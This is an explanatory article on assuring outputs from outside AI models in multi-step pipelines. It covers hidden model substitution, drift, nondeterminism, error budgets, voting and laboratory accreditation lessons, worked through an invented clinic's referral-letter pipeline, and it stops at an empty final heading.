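# Assuring outputs from third-party models in multi-model AI pipelines

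## The pipeline, the outside models and what the operator cannot see

In an AI pipeline, several models each do one step of a job and pass their output to the next. Many products that look like a single assistant work this way. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an office assistant that answers staff questions about purchasing policy. Software first retrieves the relevant clauses, a language model drafts an answer from them, and a verifier scores the draft. Depending on the score, the assistant sends the answer or holds it for a human reviewer. Each step relies on the previous step's output, so an early mistake can carry through to the final output and get worse along the way.

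The operator is the organisation that runs a pipeline and is responsible for its final output. Operators often haven't trained any of the models they use and don't own any of the computers that run them. They rely on outside models, which are run by other organisations and which the operator can query but not inspect. Assuring such a pipeline means collecting evidence on whether its output can be trusted, and claiming no more than that evidence supports.

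### An example: a clinic's referral letters

The running example is an invented clinic that processes 10,000 referral letters a month from family doctors asking its specialists to see a patient. One outside model transcribes each scanned letter, a second extracts the facts (name, date of birth, medicines and doses, reason for referral, urgency), a third writes a half-page summary for the specialist, and a fourth checks the summary against the transcription. The fourth model is a gate, a check between steps that can stop, repeat or escalate an output. At one request per step, the clinic sends 40,000 requests a month.

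Suppose a letter lists warfarin, a blood thinner, at 3 mg a day, and the first model transcribes it as 8 mg. The extracted facts and the summary will both contain 8 mg. Because the summary matches the transcription, the checking model will pass the letter. The specialist reads the summary and opens the scan only if something looks odd.

### Who stands in the chain

The developer is the organisation that trained a model, and the host is the organisation whose computers run it. They are often the same company but can differ, especially with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and host. A gateway forwards requests to models that other organisations run. The provider is whoever sells the operator access to a model, whether developer, host or gateway.

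*Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) explains that gateways are convenient because one access key and one bill cover many companies' models. However, the operator may not know which company handled a request. OpenRouter, one such gateway, sends most traffic to cheap hosts by default. According to its documentation, *Models & Routing*, it chooses among hosts without recent outages with a probability proportional to the inverse square of their price. A host that charges $1 per million tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) is nine times as likely to receive a request as one that charges $3. Two referral letters sent a second apart may therefore go to different companies' machines. The clinic can prevent this by listing the hosts it accepts and switching off backups, but it has to know that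 the default exists.

### What a request and its reply contain

The operator sends each request to an endpoint, a network address together with a model name. Anthropic's *Create a Message* is the reference page for its Claude models. A basic request contains the model's name, the messages and a maximum length for the reply. The operator can add standing instructions (the system prompt), tools, a required output format and various settings. The response contains an identifier, the text, a model name, the reason the model stopped, counts of the tokens it read and wrote, and a few service details such as the processing region. No field gives the model's numerical precision or the version of the software that served it.

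The model name in the reply does help when a provider openly switches models. In a fallback, the provider hands a request to another model when the first declines or is unavailable. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the operator opts in, only a refusal by a safety classifier triggers the switch, and the reply names the model that answered. OpenRouter accepts a setting of the same name, but according to its *Model Fallbacks*, the gateway runs the fallback itself and also triggers it on rate limits and downtime, when Anthropic would return an error. If the clinic hits a rate limit, the same request could therefore return an error when sent directly to Anthropic and a summary written by a different model when sent through OpenRouter.

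### What stays out of sight

A declared fallback is easy to detect because the provider reports it. For everything else, the operator has little evidence. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who sends a prompt and receives text, sometimes with token probabilities, but cannot access the model's weights (its trained parameters) or the machines it runs on.

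The operator can see neither the model's weights nor their numerical precision. A host can store each parameter in 16 bits, or compress the model by rounding to 8 or 4. For a model with 70 billion parameters, compression cuts the memory for the weights from 140 gigabytes to 70 or 35, but it may reduce accuracy. OpenRouter lets operators filter hosts by precision, though one of the listed values is "unknown". Serving a compressed copy, or a different model altogether, under the name the operator asked for is substitution. Cai and colleagues call cost the obvious motive but add that a host under heavy load may reroute requests without meaning to cheat anyone. Lin and colleagues found signs of substitution when they audited ten commercial gateways.

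Asking a model what it is is not a reliable way to identify it. Cai and colleagues put identity questions to four open-weight models and got, at best, the name of the model family and its developer. Direct questions about size or precision succeeded less than 5% of the time. When the researchers placed an instruction ahead of the conversation telling three of the models that they were Llama, made by Meta, self-identification became much less accurate. More generally, a host or gateway can put its own instructions in front of the operator's, and the reply may not show them.

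The operator also cannot read everything it pays for. According to Anthropic's migration guide for Claude Opus 5, by default the model reasons before it answers, Anthropic bills this reasoning as output, and the reply omits the reasoning text, though the operator can request a summary.

Operators cannot be sure that an outside model runs with the settings they request. Temperature, for example, controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each token. Anthropic rejects any request to Claude Opus 5 that changes it, so the operator finds out. For Claude Sonnet 5, OpenRouter accepts such a request and silently ignores the setting. Hosts behind OpenRouter may also ignore settings they do not support, unless the operator requires support for every setting in the request. A log of requests sent is therefore weak evidence of how the model ran.

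*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), a paper on variability in model outputs, points out that providers may also put a new version of a model behind an old name without announcing it. The result is drift, a change over time in what an endpoint returns while its name stays the same. OpenAI offers a field called a system fingerprint to help customers notice changes in its service. A new fingerprint gives the clinic a reason to check the summaries, but it does not show whether they got better or worse.

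### Four questions that are easily confused

"Can we trust this model?" mixes up several questions, and evidence on one of them may be worthless for another.

| Question | What the operator would have to compare | How it could go wrong in the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Is it the named model? | The model that answered, with the model ordered | A host serves an 8-bit copy of the extraction model under the full model's name |
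| Is it running correctly? | The endpoint's outputs, with those of the same model properly set up | A gateway cuts off the last page of long letters before the right model sees them |
| Has it changed? | This month's outputs, with earlier outputs for the same letters | A new version appears behind the old name, and summaries stop listing allergies |
| Is its answer right for this task? | The output, with the letter itself | The genuine, unchanged model misreads a handwritten dose |

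Cai and colleagues state the auditor's problem as a hypothesis test, which makes the separation easier to see. Write *P*(*y*|*x*) for the probability that a model returns text *y* when given prompt *x*. An honest provider is one for which

*P*<sub>actual</sub>(*y*|*x*) = *P*<sub>specified</sub>(*y*|*x*) for every prompt *x* of the kind the user sends.

The left side describes what the endpoint returns, and the right side what the named model would return. If the two differ, something is wrong with either the model's identity or its operation, but the test alone can't show which. Detecting drift requires comparing the endpoint's current distribution with its earlier one. An endpoint that has served the wrong model since the first day would show no drift.

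The equation does not cover whether a warfarin dose is correct. A provider could satisfy it while the named model misreads one handwritten letter in fifty, and a cheap substitute could read the same letters well. The clinic ultimately cares about the last row of the table, but it still needs the other three, because an accuracy test on 500 letters in March is informative about April only if the same model is still running in the same way.

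### The laboratory parallel

Laboratories have worked on a version of this problem for decades, and three of their tools recur below.

- Accreditation is formal recognition by an independent body that a laboratory is competent to do specified tests.
- A proficiency test is a check in which a laboratory analyses samples whose correct results the organiser knows.
- A round-robin study is a comparison in which several laboratories process the same items. For AI, the participants can be several providers.

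The most important similarity is that a hospital also reports results from laboratories it does not run. It sends out a tube of blood and receives a number, and a doctor acts on that number without having seen the instrument or the person who operated it. Accreditation and proficiency testing exist because a laboratory's own assurances are a poor reason to rely on its results. Testing is easier for the clinic in one respect, because copies of a letter are identical and do not spoil, while organisers of laboratory proficiency tests must make sure that every participant gets practically the same sample.

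In other respects it is harder. A hospital knows which laboratory received the tube, but a clinic that leaves its gateway on the default settings may have each letter processed by a different host. Model outputs also vary between runs on the same input. Some of this variation is deliberate, because models normally pick each token partly at random. But Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that hosted models' answers still vary at temperature zero, where the model always takes the most probable token.

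The cause is how computers round numbers. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives the same result. If the machine adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010, so the order of addition changes the sum. Hosts process many customers' requests together in batches, and *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a different batch size can change the order in which the software adds the same numbers. When two candidate tokens are almost tied, the tiny difference can determine which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards may then differ.

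Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) measured the effect in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* They gave a small model school mathematics problems alone and in batches of 32, and 53.8% of its answers differed in at least one token between the two conditions. No token choice changed when they reran inputs alone as a control, so the variation came from the batching. They also found that the variation could vanish at certain input lengths and return at others, so a clinic that checks repeatability on letters of one length might wrongly conclude that it has no problem. Many of the differences are presumably harmless rewordings, but some affect results. *CoRun* (2026), a paper on making outputs repeatable, cites tests by Atıl and colleagues in which every hosted model varied, with a gap of up to 70% between the best and worst task results obtainable from repeated runs.

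Laboratory measurements also vary, so variation in model outputs would not by itself invalidate the comparison with laboratories. Laboratories handle variation by repeating a measurement and calculating the spread around the assigned value, which is the result treated as correct when participants are scored. This works because the results are numbers. Nobody can average two summaries of a letter, and two summaries may both be good even if they share few phrases.

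The parallel therefore holds better for some steps than for others. A date of birth or a drug dose has one correct value, so the clinic can score the extraction model much as an organiser scores a laboratory. Transcription also has one correct answer, except for illegible words on which careful human readers would disagree. The clinic can score the checking model's verdict as right or wrong once someone has established whether the summary contains an error. The summary itself has no assigned value until the clinic decides what a summary must include, what it may leave out, and which mistakes would count as failures.

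## How errors in one model reach the final output

An error budget sets how many wrong outputs an operator will accept and divides that number among the steps that could cause them. It limits the residual error, which is the share of all items that are still wrong when they leave the pipeline after every check. If the clinic accepts a residual error of 1%, it accepts 100 wrong letters a month. It can then work out how often each model may be wrong.

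### Deciding what the pipeline may get wrong

Google's *Embracing Risk*, a chapter on running large online services, explains that the product definition of a safety-critical system usually includes its risk tolerance. For other services, engineers have to work out the risk tolerance with the product's owners. At the clinic, that means asking the specialists who act on the summaries and whoever is responsible for patient safety.

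In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) audited three commercial products that draft clinical notes from consultations. They found verified failures in between 28% and 97% of the notes, depending on the standard applied. A 1% error budget for letters therefore means little until the clinic has agreed on what makes a letter wrong and written it down.

A single percentage also doesn't show how severe the errors are, since a misspelled street name and a tenfold overdose each count as one wrong letter. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, calculate risk as the probability of a violation times its expected severity. They exclude the resulting safety score from their overall reliability score because averaging could hide the catastrophic harm caused by an agent that behaves safely the other 99% of the time. The clinic could similarly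 set two budgets: 1% for letters with any error, and 0.1%, or ten letters a month, for letters with an error that could change a patient's treatment.

### The product rule

The simplest way to combine the error rates of several steps rests on two assumptions, which *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) states explicitly. Errors at different steps are independent, and the final answer is right if and only if every step is right. The probability that several independent events all happen is the product of their probabilities. If the clinic's first three models are right on shares *p*<sub>1</sub>, *p*<sub>2</sub> and *p*<sub>3</sub> of letters, then

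*P*(letter correct) = *p*<sub>1</sub> × *p*<sub>2</sub> × *p*<sub>3</sub>.

Suppose transcription is right 99% of the time, extraction 98% and the summary 97%. Multiplying these rates gives 94.1% of letters correct. In a month of 10,000 letters, transcription introduces errors into 100, extraction into 198 (2%) of the remaining 9,900, and the summary model into 291 (3%) of the 9,702 still correct. That makes 589 wrong letters, or 5.9%, although no single model is wrong more than 3% of the time. When error rates are this small, adding them (1 + 2 + 3 = 6%) gives nearly the same answer.

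The fourth model checks the summaries. If it catches a share *c* of the wrong letters and staff correct those, the residual error is

(1 − *c*) × (1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub>*p*<sub>3</sub>).

A checker that catches 70% of the wrong letters leaves 1.8% of all letters wrong, or 177 a month, while one that catches 40% leaves 3.5% wrong, or 353 a month.

The clinic can set an error budget by running the same calculation backwards. To get down to 1% with the checker that catches 70%, the first three models together may spoil at most 3.3% of letters. The clinic could allow 1% for transcription, 1% for extraction and 1.3% for the summary. Transcription already meets its allowance, but extraction would have to halve its error rate and the summary model would have to cut its rate by more than half. Alternatively, the clinic could keep all three models and look for a checker that catches 83%.

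Engineers who manage the availability of online services have a stricter rule of thumb. Google expects each critical dependency to have one more nine than the service that relies on it, so a service that promises 99.99% availability needs dependencies that offer 99.999%. By that rule, a clinic aiming for 99% correct letters would need every model to be right 99.9% of the time. The comparison has limits because a wrong dose is usually harder to notice than an outage. AWS's *Availability with dependencies* warns that multiplying suppliers' figures gives only a rough order of magnitude, partly because some suppliers offer no figure, but it states more firmly that a system with fewer dependencies is less likely to fail. If the summary model could work directly from the transcription and still be right 97% of the time, dropping the extraction step would raise the share of correct letters from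 94.1% to 96.0%.

### When the steps are not independent

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) uses a coin toss to show how the first assumption can fail. Two steps each succeed half the time, so the product rule predicts that both succeed in a quarter of runs. The true figure is a half if both steps succeed on heads, and zero if one succeeds on heads and the other on tails. The clinic is probably closer to the first case, because a long, badly organised letter may confuse both the extraction model and the summary model. When both models make errors on the same letters, fewer letters are wrong than the rule predicts.

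The clinic can avoid the assumption by measuring extraction accuracy on correctly transcribed letters, and summary accuracy on letters that the first two models handled correctly. This works because the probability that all three steps are right always equals the probability that the first is right, times the probability that the second is right given that the first was, times the probability that the third is right given that both earlier ones were.

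In *APIFlow-Bench*, Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) compared the product rule with real results. They gave 19 models chains of up to 20 dependent software tasks and also tested each task on its own. For chains of two, the single-task results predicted a success rate of 84.3%, and the models achieved 84.4%. For chains of 20, the prediction was 41.4%, but the models achieved 74.4%. The researchers suggest this gap arose because they did not grade every intermediate result and because a model that copes with the early tasks in a chain tends to cope with the later ones. The clinic's chain is short and uses a different model at each step, so its estimate is unlikely to be wrong by 33 percentage points.

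*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, argues that long runs go wrong faster than a constant error rate would predict, and suggests that this may be because agents cannot recover from early mistakes. That explanation is incomplete, because the product rule already treats every error as permanent. For runs to do worse than the rule predicts, later steps would have to be more error-prone than earlier ones.

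### Repairs, losses and amplification

The second assumption, that the output is right exactly when every step is right, can fail in both directions. Sometimes a later model repairs an earlier mistake. In *AI_LectureNote* (2026), a study of transcribed medical lectures, a speech model transcribed "Inhalation" as "Annihilation" in a lecture on anthrax, and a language model later restored the right word. In a lecture on cancer drugs, however, the study's processing introduced an error by confusing two classes of drug. Repair works when the mistake looks absurd in context. A later model could correct a misspelled drug name, but it would have no cue that 8 mg of warfarin was a mistake, because that is a plausible dose.

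The final output can be wrong even when every model does its own job, because information gets lost between models. In *The Decomposition Tax*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested two versions of pipelines that solve mathematics problems. In one, each step saw only the previous step's output, and in the other it also saw the original problem. The small open-weight model Gemma 3 12B solved 15.0% of problems in the first version of a four-step pipeline and 55.5% in the second. Accuracy losses were largest where a step condensed the problem into a list of quantities. In a three-step pipeline, telling that step to keep every stated relationship between the quantities cut the same model's loss from 36.5 to 7.0 percentage points.

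The clinic's extraction model condenses letters in a similar way. A list containing "warfarin" and "stomach bleed" may be accurate but omit that the doctor stopped the warfarin because of the bleed. Bu and colleagues found that the best remedy was to show the original again to the step after the lossy handoff. Showing it to the step before the handoff did worse than no remedy for all seven models on one of their two problem sets. The clinic should therefore give the summary model the transcription along with the extracted facts. This would not correct the warfarin dose, because the transcription also contains the 8.

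A small increase in one model's errors can also cause a much larger increase in errors in the final output. Clinical scribes resemble the clinic's pipeline. *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India* (2026) describes them as a speech model that transcribes a recorded consultation and a language model that converts the transcript into a note. In *Beyond WER*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran 272 simulated consultations through such a pipeline, with and without background noise, and kept the language model's settings fixed. Mild room noise raised the share of wrong words in the transcripts by only 0.71 percentage points, but the share of unsafe notes doubled, from 13.6% to 27.2%. Errors in a few words caused most of the harm. In one example, a patient who could climb three or four *flights* of stairs became one who could manage three or four *steps*. A language model graded the notes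 against a reference that doctors had checked, so the exact percentages of unsafe notes depend on that model's grading.

The paired design matters as much as the result. *Cascading Hallucination in Agentic RAG* (2026) cautions that errors at neighbouring steps may coincide without either causing the other. Processing the same case twice and changing only the early step's output shows the effect of that change. The clinic can do this by altering one digit in a correct transcription and comparing the two summaries.

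*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports that teams of agents working without cross-checks amplify errors 17.2 times. This widely quoted figure does not belong in an error budget, because it estimates the extra computational work that coordination failures cause. The paper also measures the share of tasks that fail, which was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as high for teams as for a single agent.

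### Errors that become harder to see

Later models may also leave an error in place while making it harder to find. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, studied this in a chain of four models that writes financial reports. The first extracts figures from company filings, the second calculates changes and ratios, the third writes a narrative, and the fourth reviews the narrative without seeing the filings. The researchers planted 346 false figures in the first model's output, mostly by raising or lowering an amount by 15% to 40%. They then looked for these errors at every stage with GPT-4o, which didn't have the correct figures, and with a program that had them.

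| Output searched | Found by GPT-4o | Found by the program | Found by either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted figures | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Calculations | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Narrative | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewed report | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

A checker can easily compare a false cost of $71.2 billion with the filing. After the second model turns that cost into an 8.3% increase, the checker has to undo the calculation. When the third model attributes the increase to supply problems, the error reads like a sensible explanation. In the final report, neither tool could find 23.7% of the planted errors.

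Singh and Pawar model an error's path through the pipeline as a Markov process, in which the chance that the error moves on depends only on its present form. An error starts as a raw fact, becomes a derived figure, then part of a narrative, and finally becomes invisible. To estimate the chances, they put a gate after each of the first three steps in a second version of the pipeline. The gates missed 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3% of the false figures. Multiplying these rates gives a predicted survival rate of 10.6%, but the measured rate was 16.2%. With a single check at the end, 58.4% survived, compared with 60.7% with no check. Singh and Pawar advise operators to put their first gate after the first step and their second after the second. They consider a third gate not worthwhile when resources are limited.

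The case for checking early is good, but the experiment exaggerates the benefit. The end check could flag a false figure but could not correct it, whereas the clinic can hold a letter back. The gates also had reference figures to compare with, which operators often lack. The researchers attribute the gap between 10.6% and 16.2% to rounding and reformatted numbers, but multiplying the three rates also assumes that the gates catch errors independently. Together the gates caught 76.9% of the errors, only 1.5 points more than the first gate alone, so an error that passed the first gate usually passed the others too. The planted errors were also fairly large, and Singh and Pawar expect gates to miss more subtle ones.

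Evidence from unplanted failures also supports checking early. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to trace the causes of 95 failed runs in six systems of cooperating agents. The typical error entered about a fifth of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, something contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on the contradiction. The study included only failed runs, so it doesn't measure how often agents notice errors and recover. Still, the results suggest that operators should assign someone or something to look for contradictions. For example, if a referral letter gives the warfarin dose twice, the checker can compare the transcribed dose with both mentions.

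An error can pass from one model to the next without any sign that the first model was uncertain. Xia and colleagues point out that if one component does not pass on its uncertainty, people further along cannot recover it. The transcription model may have been almost evenly split between 3 and 8, but the next model receives only an 8. The clinic can instruct the first model to mark digits it cannot read clearly, and require the later models to keep the mark.

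This raises the clinic's estimate of its residual error from 1.8% to 2.5%. Its checker compares the summary with the transcription, so it cannot detect transcription errors. If it catches 70% of the other 489 wrong letters, it misses 147, and the 100 letters with transcription errors also get through, for a total of 247. The transcription errors alone use up the whole 1% budget, however good the checker becomes. A second gate that compared the transcription with the scan and caught 70% of the transcription errors would bring the residual error back to 1.8%.

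### Why copies of the last model cannot help

An operator may try to reduce a model's errors by running several copies and taking a vote. In *The Six Sigma Agent*, a paper from a company that promotes this design, Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) calculate that if five models are each wrong 5% of the time, their vote is wrong only 0.11% of the time. The calculation assumes that the models' errors are independent, which is doubtful for models with similar training. It also covers only the errors that the models make themselves.

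Suppose the clinic runs three summary models and their vote never introduces an error. Transcription and extraction still introduce errors into 1 − 0.99 × 0.98 = 2.98% of letters before they reach the summary models. All three models receive the same wrong dose of 8 mg and will probably repeat it, which could make it look more trustworthy.

Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, make the same argument about a pipeline that looks up official hazard statements for chemicals. One agent finds the page for a substance, another captures it as images, and a third reads the images. If the first finds the wrong page, extra copies of the third will all read the wrong page. The researchers also account for the software that counts the votes. If it fails with probability *v*, and at least two of the three copies fail with probability *Φ*, then

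*P*(voted answer wrong) = *v* + (1 − *v*) × *Φ*.

However many copies the operator adds, the result cannot fall below *v*.

One study tested voting on the reading step alone by giving three different models the same saved pages. On substances with several hazard statements, the best model failed in none of 70 runs, the second in 7 of 69 and the weakest in 30 of 70. The vote failed once in 70 runs, when one model was unavailable and the vote relied on the other two. Voting protected the pipeline from the two weaker models' errors but did no better than the best model alone. The study covered only nine substances, so these figures are illustrative, but the advice to compare a vote with the best single model rather than the average applies generally.

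Tunctürk and colleagues also show that a pipeline's error rate depends on its mix of inputs. They calculate an error rate for each kind of input and weight it by that kind's share of the total. Suppose the clinic's transcription model is wrong on 0.5% of typed letters and 3% of handwritten ones. If a fifth of letters are handwritten, the overall rate is 0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 3% = 1%. If the handwritten share doubles, the rate rises to 1.5%, even though the model has not changed. A clinic that knows only that 10% to 40% of its letters are handwritten should put a range of 0.75% to 1.5% in its budget.

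### Ranking the models by the harm their errors can do

Operators rarely have the resources to test every outside model equally, and the model that errs most often may not pose the greatest risk. Safety engineers have a standard method for deciding which failures matter most, called failure mode and effects analysis. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) explains that they list the ways each component can fail, with causes and effects, and then rank the failures, usually by severity and probability. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) adapts the method to AI agents and adds exposure as a third factor. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) recommends mapping which agents depend on which and looking for points that have no backup.

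1. List the ways in which each model's output could be wrong.
2. Follow each error forward to the final output, and note which later steps could repair or catch it. If none could, that model is a single point of failure.
3. Estimate how many items a month would leave the pipeline with the error.
4. Ask the people who use the output what share of those errors could do serious harm.
5. Rank the models by the number of harmful errors that get through, and give the most testing to those at the top. Any error that could be catastrophic needs its own test, however rare it seems.

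For the clinic, suppose the specialists judge that 40% of transcription errors could change a patient's treatment, compared with 30% of extraction errors and 10% of summary errors. These shares are invented, like the clinic's other figures.

| Model | Wrong letters it causes | Wrong letters that reach a specialist | Of these, potentially harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription | 100 | 100 | 40 |
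| Extraction | 198 | 59 | 18 |
| Summary | 291 | 87 | 9 |

The summary model makes almost three times as many errors as the transcription model, yet it comes last. Together, the three models send specialists about 67 potentially harmful letters a month, against a budget of ten.

The checking model needs a different calculation because it creates no errors in the letters. If it stopped working and passed every letter, 342 more wrong letters would reach the specialists each month, 62 of them potentially harmful. The likelihood of this failure is unknown, but it would do more harm than any other model's usual errors. The clinic should therefore test the transcription and checking models most heavily.

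Changing the pipeline can change which model needs the most testing. If the clinic adds the gate that compares transcriptions with scans, and it catches 70% of the errors, harmful transcription errors fall from 40 a month to 12. Extraction, with 18 harmful errors a month, then needs more testing than transcription.

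## Choosing a supplier: what accreditation and documents can show

The clinic now knows which models to test most heavily, but it has to choose suppliers before it has any test results of its own. At that stage it mostly has documents, such as certificates, published accuracy figures and contract terms. A hospital choosing an outside laboratory is in a similar position, and can ask whether the laboratory is accredited.

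### How a laboratory gets accredited

Accreditation bodies assess testing laboratories against ISO/IEC 17025, *General requirements for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories* (2017), which ISO last confirmed in 2023. Medical laboratories usually work to a related standard, ISO 15189. IECEx's *Checklist for Testing and Calibration Laboratories* (2018), written for laboratories that test electrical equipment, reproduces the requirements of ISO/IEC 17025 clause by clause.

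A laboratory begins by stating its scope, the list of tests it claims to be competent to perform. The United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) grants accreditation for a particular test, on particular equipment, at a particular site, so accreditation does not cover everything a laboratory does. UKAS's *Schedule of Accreditation* (2025) for the forensic company Eurofins runs to 54 pages, with columns for the material tested, the property measured, the technique and the location. It is the 119th issue, so customers need to check that they have the current one.

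Experts then assess whether the laboratory can do what it has listed. UKAS typically visits the site, talks to staff and sometimes carries out sampling exercises. The laboratory has to show that it has validated any method it developed or modified, that its equipment is accurate enough, and that its records would allow someone to repeat the work. It must also resolve any problems the assessors find. An independent decision-maker within UKAS then rules on the application. Before the pandemic, the whole process took medical laboratories 6 to 12 months.

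The standard also requires laboratories to compare their results with those of other laboratories, where suitable comparisons exist. They can use proficiency tests, other comparisons, or both. The standard lists blind samples only as one of eleven internal checks that a laboratory should use where appropriate.

Accreditation lasts for a set period. Assessors make surveillance visits during that period, and the accreditation body reviews the accreditation at the end of it. A laboratory can lose accreditation for some of its work or give it up voluntarily. Police Professional's *Forensic test firm suspends lab services as 6,000 ‘manipulated’ toxicology reports retested* describes how Randox Testing Services partially suspended its accreditation at one site and stopped using one technique there.

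Accreditation bodies in different countries recognise each other's decisions through the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation. A British customer can therefore rely on an accreditation from Accredia, the Italian counterpart of UKAS, without paying for a second assessment.

### Who answers for work sent elsewhere

ISO/IEC 17025 allows laboratories to send work to other laboratories under certain conditions. The laboratory must evaluate the outside provider before using it, monitor its performance and keep records of both. It must tell the customer which activities the outside provider will perform and get the customer's approval. Its report must clearly identify the outside results, and the laboratory is responsible for everything in the report except information that the customer supplied.

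European Accreditation's *Question on Externally provided products and services* says that a laboratory may use an outside provider permanently but cannot claim accreditation for work the provider does on an ongoing basis.

If the clinic were a laboratory, it couldn't claim accreditation for transcription, extraction, summarising or checking, because outside models do all four permanently. It could claim accreditation only for what it does itself, such as choosing the models and reviewing letters that the checking model holds back. It would still be responsible for every summary, which is a sensible rule for AI pipelines too, whatever the law requires. The clinic should also tell specialists which parts of a summary come from outside models, as a laboratory would in its report.

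### Immensa: the accreditation that nobody checked

In autumn 2021, a private laboratory in Wolverhampton run by Immensa Health Clinic told tens of thousands of people that they did not have COVID-19 when they probably did. According to the UK Health Security Agency's *Final report of the Serious Untoward Incident investigation*, the laboratory ran 417,000 PCR tests for the government's testing programme between 2 September and 12 October and reported 9,000 positives, or 2.2%. The agency (UKHSA), which took over the programme that October, calculated that about 52,000, or 12.5%, should have been positive. This gave a first estimate of 43,000 false negatives, which UKHSA later revised to about 39,000. The immediate cause was that staff had set the wrong thresholds for how much virus counted as a positive result.

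The laboratory had no accreditation, but when UKHSA announced the problem on 15 October, its chief executive described the laboratory as fully accredited. UKAS promptly contradicted this, according to evidence published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025), and UKHSA's investigators later called the statement inaccurate.

Both of the government's contracts with Immensa required UKAS accreditation. Officials decided not to apply these clauses, and the investigators found no record of the decision. Waiving accreditation had made sense early in the pandemic, when no laboratory could get accredited for the new tests quickly enough. For the second contract, the testing programme asked bidders to confirm that they were *willing* to become accredited. Bidders who said no were automatically rejected, so the question could not distinguish good laboratories from bad ones. The programme had no formal process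 to follow up the answers.

The programme also had its own audit form with 34 criteria, which staff completed mainly from paperwork supplied by the laboratory. They completed it after signing the contract, so they did not use it to choose a supplier. During the first contract, staff tried six or seven times to complete the form for Wolverhampton and failed, although they had already approved the laboratory to start testing. They signed it off on 26 August 2021, a week before the first samples under the second contract arrived.

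Immensa had applied to UKAS for accreditation in December 2020, but only for private testing, such as tests for travellers. The laboratory used two test systems, one from PerkinElmer and one from Nonacus, and in August 2021 it dropped PerkinElmer from the application. It then tested the government's samples with the PerkinElmer system, which had the wrong thresholds. On 17 September, two weeks into the failure, UKAS assessors conditionally recommended accreditation for the Nonacus test at the same laboratory. They may well have been right about that test, but a customer who heard only that UKAS had recommended Immensa would have learned nothing about the test used on the customer's samples.

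Staff made a similar mistake about an Italian laboratory that had processed samples under the first contract and was owned by Immensa's parent company. They recorded it as accredited in Italy, but the investigators learned from Accredia that it was only registered. Mutual recognition would have allowed the programme to rely on an Italian accreditation if the laboratory had held one.

The failure came to light because people could compare the laboratory's negative PCR results with their earlier positive rapid tests. A public health team logged the first such case in Bristol on 8 September, but the reviews that followed focused on whether the rapid tests were wrong. On 7 October, epidemiologists showed that the mismatches clustered in certain regions, especially the South West. Staff then traced the barcodes of mismatched samples to Immensa and suspended testing there on 12 October.

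An earlier warning about the laboratory had concerned the opposite problem. In March 2021 a Welsh microbiologist reported an unusually high rate of positive results among care home staff without symptoms. The testing programme asked Immensa to explain and forwarded the company's answer to Wales without any analysis of its own. A customer who handles complaints this way depends on the supplier to find its own mistakes.

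It is unclear whether accreditation would have prevented the false negatives. UKHSA's investigators could not conclude that fixing any single weakness in contracting or monitoring would have prevented them, but they recommended making accreditation the default requirement for outside laboratories. The case is therefore stronger evidence about careless buying than about accreditation.

### Randox: accredited, but still unreliable

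Randox Testing Services analysed blood samples for police forces, mostly in drug-driving cases. Randox's statement *RTS* notes that UKAS had accredited the company's practices. In January 2017 the company investigated an anomaly in a forensic report, found manipulated quality-control data and informed the police. According to Randox, the accreditation agency's many audits had missed the manipulation, as had other forensic companies and defence experts. But Your Expert Witness' *1184 drug driving convictions challenged after lab arrests* describes a driver whose expert found several analytical problems in a Randox report. The case against him collapsed that February.

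The number of suspect results grew as investigators looked further back. The National Police Chiefs' Council's *Coordinated police operation underway to retest manipulated forensic tests* (2017) put it at more than 6,000 samples in May 2017. By November the Council had identified more than 10,000 cases across 42 police force areas. Three quarters were traffic offences, but the rest included violent crimes, sexual offences and unexplained deaths. The Week's *Dozens of offences quashed after forensic manipulation* reported that courts had cleared at least 40 convicted drivers and prosecutors had dropped another 50 cases. Randox said that fewer than 10% of retests had ended a drug-driving case. Most of the suspect results may therefore have been good enough, but only retesting could show which.

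Police closed their investigation of seven suspects in November 2024 without seeking charges. *Regulator's notification 07-2024* (Forensic Science Regulator, 2024) gives their reasons as an "unprecedented mass of materials" and a lack of money to analyse it. The regulator had no statutory power to investigate until July 2022, after the case began.

Accreditation is poorly suited to catching this kind of misconduct. Assessors use quality-control data to judge whether a laboratory's measurements are reliable, so someone who falsifies the data also falsifies the evidence for accreditation. An AI provider's own accuracy figures have the same weakness. Even an honest provider can mislead a customer by choosing favourable test cases. The clinic should treat such figures as a reason to test a model, and base its claims on the results.

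Retesting was possible because the manipulation had not affected the samples themselves. The clinic should likewise keep its scanned letters so that it can process them again with another model if it later loses confidence in the one it used.

### What exists for AI

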